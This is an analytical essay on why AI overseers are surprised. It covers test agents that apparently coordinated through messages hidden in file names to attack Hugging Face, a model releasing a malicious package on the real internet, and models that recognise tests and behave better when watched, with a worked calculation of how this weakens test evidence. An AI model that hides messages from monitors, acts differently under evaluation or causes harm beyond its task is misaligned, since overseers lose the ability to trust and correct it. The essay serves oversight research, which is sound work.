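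### Named in a paper, missing from the control room

The attack Hugging Face disclosed raises the question of whether a failure still counts as a fundamental surprise if researchers have already described its type. In its disclosure, quoted in *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* (2026), Hugging Face said the attack matched an "agentic attacker" scenario that "the industry has been forecasting". The general idea of accidents from interacting AI systems was older still. *Viewpoint*, a 2023 essay, had applied Perrow's theory of accidents to AI and noted that algorithms would increasingly interact with one another directly.

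At OpenAI, however, the people running the tests had set up the tests as if each agent would work alone. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, could understand how they might not notice that a tiny share of their agents were leaving messages in file names on a software server. A staff member could have read about the scenario and still not have connected it with an odd file name.

In practice, we can treat a type of failure as part of an overseer's working mental model if knowing about it changes what she measures, permits or does. If she has only read about it, she may recognise the event sooner, but her surprise can still be fundamental. By this standard, cooperation between agents was part of the mental model of some researchers, but not of the leaders who approved the restart of the tests on 7 July.

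The test should not be too strict, because overseers may know about a risk and reasonably accept it. AISI had considered what might happen if its agents had internet access. If overseers considered a danger and recorded why they accepted it, a bad outcome does not necessarily mean they misunderstood the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that researchers have described many failure types, but we can't infer much from this about what will surprise overseers, because someone still has to turn a description into an alarm, an access rule or a drill. They themselves doubt that governments do such work well. In 2026, they warned that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies were poorly defended against cyberattacks. They also noted that the US government had taken no concrete action on transparency or auditing, measures that people on both sides of the debate support.

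### Learning more slowly than the systems change

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the top model kept its place for a median of about seven weeks. If an organisation needs a year to study a surprise and change its practices, the leading model may change about seven times in that time.

Fundamental learning after past accidents took much longer than a year. Nine years after Three Mile Island, the National Research Council panel thought the nuclear industry still had not fully learned the lesson. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes a similar delay after the Morris worm. In November 1988, a graduate student released a program meant to measure the size of the internet. A mistake in the code made it spread out of control and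 reach about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network.

System administrators contained the worm by contacting anyone they could reach. Five weeks later, officials announced a Computer Emergency Response Team, which began with four part-time workers. But when the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no such team, and connecting the teams took until about 2005. The hardest problem was getting them to trust one another, according to research by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke that the essay cites. At a rate of once every seven weeks, the lead on Epoch's index would change more than 120 times in the 17 years between the worm and 2005.

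Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this comparison uses the wrong timescale. In their view, AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, and deployment is slow because organisations have to change how they work. In slides for a lecture on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan was optimistic about catastrophic risks and summed up society's readiness as "We have work to do but we're on track."

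The attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with this reply, because it happened during a test and most of the agents used a model that OpenAI had not released. If the test counts as a kind of deployment because the agents could reach the outside world, then slow adoption by businesses doesn't give overseers much time, since a developer can start testing a new model as soon as it exists.

A better objection is that a model that takes the lead on an index may not behave in a new way. Most lessons about one model probably apply to the next, much as a pilot doesn't have to relearn flying for every new aircraft. In his 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reported that the accuracy of leading models had risen dramatically over about two years, but their reliability by only five or ten percentage points.

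Narayanan used "reliability" to mean several things that an average score doesn't show. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time may complete the same seven tasks out of ten every time, or it may fail unpredictably on any of the ten. An overseer can use the first agent for the tasks it does well. The second will surprise her often, but once she knows that its failures are unpredictable, most of those surprises will be situational. Narayanan's figures suggest that some beliefs about AI remain useful even after the leading system has changed several times.

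Learning can also be much faster than it was after 1979 or 1988. OpenAI published new rules for stopping its tests about six weeks after the attack. Hugging Face used AI to search a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct what the agents had done. But changing a rule or reconstructing an attack is easier than changing a whole industry's beliefs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that alignment is not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to a summary in the newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade*. A fast pace is most dangerous when a new model invalidates a belief that overseers carried over from its predecessor without checking.

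### Systems that recognise a test

Advanced AI could overturn the belief that a system will behave in use as it did in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor's hypothetical paperclip robot fails its early tests because it behaves the same way in testing as it would in use. If a system can detect a test, its good behaviour in a minor task is weaker evidence of how it will behave in an important one.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that believing they were in a test made models less likely to act covertly.

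A calculation with invented figures shows how much this can weaken a test. An overseer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her system misbehaves one time in ten, but only when it believes a situation is real, and a 95 per cent chance that it always behaves well. She runs 100 independent tests, and the system passes them all.

- If a misbehaving system never recognised a test, it would pass all 100 with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Her 5 per cent would fall to roughly one in 700,000.
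- If it recognised nine tests out of ten, it would fail each test with a probability of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. It would pass all 100 with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and her 5 per cent would fall only to about 1.9.

The tests may not be independent, either. If they all contain the same obvious sign that they are tests, such as a fictional company name, 100 passes may provide little more evidence than one.

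The overseer is then like the Israeli analysts in 1973, who still took reassurance from their list of warning signs after Sadat had changed his plan. A set of tests is also a list of signs, and if a system behaves differently when it recognises the tests, adding more of the same kind will only strengthen the overseer's mistaken belief.

Sadat, however, had a plan and wanted to hide it, whereas a model that behaves better in tests may only have learned to be careful in situations that resemble its training. A model may also mistake a real setting for a simulated one, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it released a malicious package on the real internet. And while people in Cairo knew what Egypt intended, there may be nobody who knows beforehand what a model will do.

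Overseers also have advantages over a model that Israeli intelligence did not have over Egypt. They can rerun a situation with one detail changed, read the model's written reasoning and examine its internal activity. Narayanan and Kapoor count such access among the defender's advantages and think better AI will also improve the detection of deception, but Pachocki has warned that the ability to monitor models is eroding fast.

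More realistic tests would help, but they are riskier, as AISI found when it gave its agents access to the real internet. A test that no system can distinguish from reality may have to be partly real, so any failure during it can do harm.

### Unlisted hazards in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually describes the system and where it will operate, lists the hazards, and shows how each one is controlled. No one can prove that the list is complete, so a safety case also needs some way to deal with hazards missing from it.

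They can argue that they searched thoroughly, using several methods and independent reviewers. They can also add protections that do not depend on the cause of a failure, and leave a margin for error. Some safety cases record *defeaters*, which are reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, and specify events that would require a new review. Matthiesen and colleagues recommend criticising every recognised assumption and working out what would happen if it were false. They doubt that a resilience strategy based mainly on a list of threats will succeed.

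The word "recognised" is important because reviewers cannot criticise an assumption that none of them has noticed. In aviation, even known information has failed to reach the safety argument. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious design flaws, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. They treated the search for hazards as paperwork to confirm that belief.

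AI developers can cover hazards they haven't listed in a way that aircraft designers mostly can't. In a 2024 proposal for AI safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several kinds of argument. The simplest is that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. If this is true, nobody has to list the reasons why the system might try. This argument works well for weak systems, but developers can no longer use it once systems become capable enough. They then have to argue that their controls would stop the system or that it is trustworthy, and both arguments require knowing more about how it might behave.

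Even an argument from inability depends on how the system is defined. OpenAI's tests measured what one agent could do, but hundreds of agents carried out the attack. A safety case could have correctly shown that no single agent could carry out the attack and still have missed the hazard. Asking what happens if the agents can communicate would have exposed the gap, but somebody would first have had to recognise that their isolation was an assumption.

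A safety case can also require a new review after any event that its authors cannot explain, even a harmless one. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 would have met that condition. The rule still relies on people to report what they find odd and on managers to accept a delay while somebody investigates. With a new leading model every seven weeks or so, those managers may have to decide about the next system before anyone has explained what the last one did.
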